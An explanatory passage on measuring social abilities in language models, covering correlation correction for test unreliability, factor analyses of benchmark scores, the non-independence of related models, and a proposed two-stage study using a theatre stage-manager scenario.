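In Nicholson and colleagues' first two experiments, the accuracy of people's stated confidence correlated 0.24 and 0.26 with a theory-of-mind test in which they described moving triangles. With a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, the correlations were 0.06 and −0.15. These correlations are low for two abilities that supposedly share a system, but the samples were small, and unreliable tests lower correlations even when the underlying abilities are closely related.

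Psychologists can estimate what the correlation would be without random error:

r_true = r_xy ÷ √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between two tests, and r_xx and r_yy are the tests' reliabilities. Suppose a test of self-awareness and a test of theory of mind correlate 0.35, with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60. The square root of 0.50 × 0.60 is about 0.55, and dividing 0.35 by 0.55 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.64. The observed scores share 12 per cent of their variation, but the abilities behind them would share about 41 per cent. Even if both tests measured exactly the same ability, their scores would correlate only about 0.55, so a researcher who expected a correlation close to 1 would wrongly conclude that there were two abilities.

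The correction depends on good estimates of reliability. If the reliabilities in this example were estimated at 0.30 and 0.40, the formula would give 1.01, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also removes only the effect of random error. If careful reading raises scores on both tests, the corrected correlation will still include that effect and will usually make it look larger.

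A language model may give nearly the same answer when asked the same question twice, but this is little evidence that the test would rank models the same way with different questions. Comparing two halves of a test, or two sets of new stories, is a more informative check of reliability. When people or models mark the answers, researchers also need to know how well the markers agree, but researchers often don't report this. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance.

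### A general factor, or model size?

Most studies of how abilities correlate in language models use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Few of these questions test social abilities, but the results show how hard it is to identify separate abilities in models.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two early factor analyses of language models' scores. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026)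 reports a higher figure, with one factor accounting for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

Model size, measured in parameters, could explain much of this pattern, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns tested the idea on 4,395 models and 19 tasks, including following a chain of logic, detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on that factor, and size explained about 47 per cent of the variation in those scores.

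Kearns then built a model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. The model also allowed for scores flattening out near chance and near 100 per cent. This time the largest factor accounted for only 41 per cent of the shared variation, and the next two for 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

The results don't quite support that conclusion. A version that adjusted the scores for flattening but left out size gave almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The adjustment therefore seems to have broken up the large factor, and adding size made little difference. In a simpler check, Kearns removed the effect of size from each task separately. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still had a great deal in common.

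Model size alone was also a poor predictor. Kearns estimated models' abilities from 18 tasks and used those estimates to predict the highest scores on the task left out. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone. An older method that doesn't allow for measurement error came close, at 1.47, and its difference from Kearns's method was not statistically significant.

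The test closest to the four components is *CogBattery*, a set of 13 psychological tasks adapted for text, which Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave to 54 open models from 23 families. The tasks cover working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning and metacognition. Cognitive control is close to self-regulation, and its tasks include naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. The social reasoning tasks are false-belief stories and questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. In the metacognition tasks, models rate their confidence or bet on their answers.

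If these groups corresponded to separate abilities in models, a model's score on one social task should help predict its score on the other. Hou and colleagues predicted a model family's score on each task from its general level on the other 12 tasks, then included its scores on tasks from the same group as predictors. This reduced the error by only 3 per cent, and the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement. They also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15 per cent did at least as well as the psychological grouping.

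Unreliable tests can't explain this result, because nearly all the scores had reliabilities above 0.86 and correcting for error changed little. The method could also detect groups as distinct as those in a comparable human sample. In 97 of 100 simulations of such groups, the correct grouping did at least as well as 95 per cent of the arbitrary ones. But the metacognition group was weak, since 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. Most of the models were also small by current standards and answered without writing out their reasoning, so the leading models might show a different structure.

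The largest common dimension in CogBattery accounted for 39 per cent of the variation. In the earlier studies, the main factor accounted for between 25 per cent (Ilić and Gignac) and 49 per cent (Burnell's comprehension factor). Model size explained about 64 per cent of the differences between models on the CogBattery dimension, and when the researchers removed its effect, the dimension accounted for 27 per cent of the variation. Size therefore explains much of models' general ability but leaves a lot unexplained. Training data may explain some of the rest, because models of equal size differ in its amount and quality, and more or better data could improve many abilities at once.

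Size and general ability are compatible explanations for the overlap, because a larger model may really be better at following events, keeping to a goal and understanding beliefs. If so, removing the effect of size from all three scores would also remove some of what the tests are meant to measure.

### Why models are not independent subjects

A factor analysis of people usually treats each person as a separate piece of evidence, but language models don't fit that assumption. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on a public leaderboard are altered or merged versions of a few base models. A thousand versions of one base model therefore provide much less separate evidence than a thousand people would. In their analysis of more than 4,000 models, who had submitted a model accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, more than its architecture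 did.

Unrelated developers also train on much of the same internet text and improve their models with the well-known benchmarks in mind, as Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. And because each generation improves on the last, newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything.

That last effect can create a general factor even when the abilities are unrelated within each generation of models. Suppose that guessing people's intentions and keeping to a goal are uncorrelated among models of the same generation, and that scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points. The next generation scores 40 points higher on both. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from each generation, the gap between generations contributes 400 to the variance of each test, and the differences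 within generations contribute 100. The correlation between the tests is then 400 ÷ 500, or 0.80, although it is zero within each generation.

Krakauer found that one dimension accounted for 90 per cent of the variation across 19 models on five benchmarks. When Krakauer divided the models by period and used four benchmarks, the figure was 92 per cent for 2023 to early 2024 and 64 per cent for the period from September 2024. Abilities may have become more specialised as companies began to train models to reason at length. But the last period had only four models, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

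Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing models from the same period and by treating each model family as one unit. Hou and colleagues took the second approach, which makes their effective sample closer to 23 than to 54. Wang and colleagues would need at least this kind of analysis to support their claim that social intelligence is nearly independent of problem-solving.

### Correlating scores or supplying a component

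Correlations are also symmetrical, so they can't show which component depends on the other, and adding more models wouldn't change that. A correlation of 0.60 between situational awareness and theory of mind could arise because beliefs are hard to infer without a record of events, or because events are hard to follow without understanding beliefs.

A researcher can test how far the components overlap by supplying one from outside and measuring the others, as Yi and colleagues did when their program kept the record of events. The dual-task experiment on people instead used up a resource and measured what got worse. Kearns also suggests altering the internal circuits linked to an ability in a model. Supplying information is cruder, but it works with commercial models whose internal circuits outsiders can't access.

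It also largely avoids the problem of shared ancestry, because it compares each model with itself. Ten related models are poor evidence of a correlation, but a rise in one model's score across hundreds of scenes is good evidence about that model. Showing that the effect is general still requires unrelated models.

If a model scores higher when given the information a component would supply, this shows only that the test required that component, not that the two abilities are the same. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the information. Llama 3 70B still lost points at rock, paper, scissors when it knew its opponent's next move. Any extra text might also raise the score by making the model more careful, so some runs should include an equally long text with no useful information.

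### A study that uses both methods

Suppose a model acts as the stage manager of an amateur theatre company. The lead actor has dropped out for medical reasons two days before the opening night. The stage manager has to find a replacement and keep the reasons private, while the rest of the cast ask questions, spread rumours and come and go. One scene like this can test all four components:

- For situational awareness, the model says who is in the room, what stage the discussion has reached and what usually happens next at such a meeting.
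- For self-regulation, researchers count how often it keeps the secret and continues to look for a replacement under pressure.
- For self-awareness, it predicts how often it will let the secret slip in scenes of this kind. Its score is how much better it does than another model with the same information about it.
- For theory of mind, it says what the understudy believes about why the actor left.

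The researchers would test each component in three formats: written questions about a transcript, a live conversation with people playing the cast, and a work task using email and a calendar. Each model would get 12 scores, each based on two separate sets of scenes so that the researchers could estimate its reliability and apply the correction. They would also need a task with little social content, such as planning the stage lighting, in the same formats to measure general ability.

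The first stage would correlate the scores across models of similar age, one from each of 30 unrelated families. Thirty is probably optimistic, and even that is a small sample. An observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.17 to 0.73, so this stage could identify only large differences between components. It would at least show whether theory of mind scores from different formats correlate more strongly with each other than with self-regulation scores, which is the basic requirement of Campbell and Fiske's table.

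In the second stage, each model would repeat the study with new scenes and one component supplied.

| Component supplied | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | An updated list of who is present and what has happened |
| Self-regulation | A program that blocks any message revealing the secret and asks for another |
| Self-awareness | The model's measured rate of letting secrets slip, and when it tends to do so |
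| Theory of mind | A statement of what each member of the cast believes and wants |
| None | Irrelevant notes of the same length as the other texts |

The researchers would ignore the score for the component they had supplied and look at the other three. If the list of events raised theory-of-mind scores from 55 to 75, while the statement of beliefs left situational awareness at 60, then the theory-of-mind test would depend on following events, but the situational-awareness test would not depend on knowing what people believe. The blocking program needs its own control, such as a program that asks for a new message at random, because a second attempt might improve the reply by itself.

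Combining the two stages would give the most information. Suppose theory of mind and self-regulation correlate 0.60 across models at first, but only 0.20 when every model has the list of events. Most of the overlap would then have come from the shared need to follow the scene. The researchers would have to check that the list hadn't made the questions so easy that nearly every model got full marks, because having so little variation in scores could also lower the correlation.

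If the correlation between theory of mind and self-regulation stayed near 0.60, researchers would compare it with how strongly each correlates with performance on the lighting task. If both correlated just as strongly with planning the lights, general ability would be enough to explain the overlap. If both correlated only weakly with the lighting task but still strongly with each other, even when one score came from written questions and the other from live conversation, a common social ability would be the better explanation.
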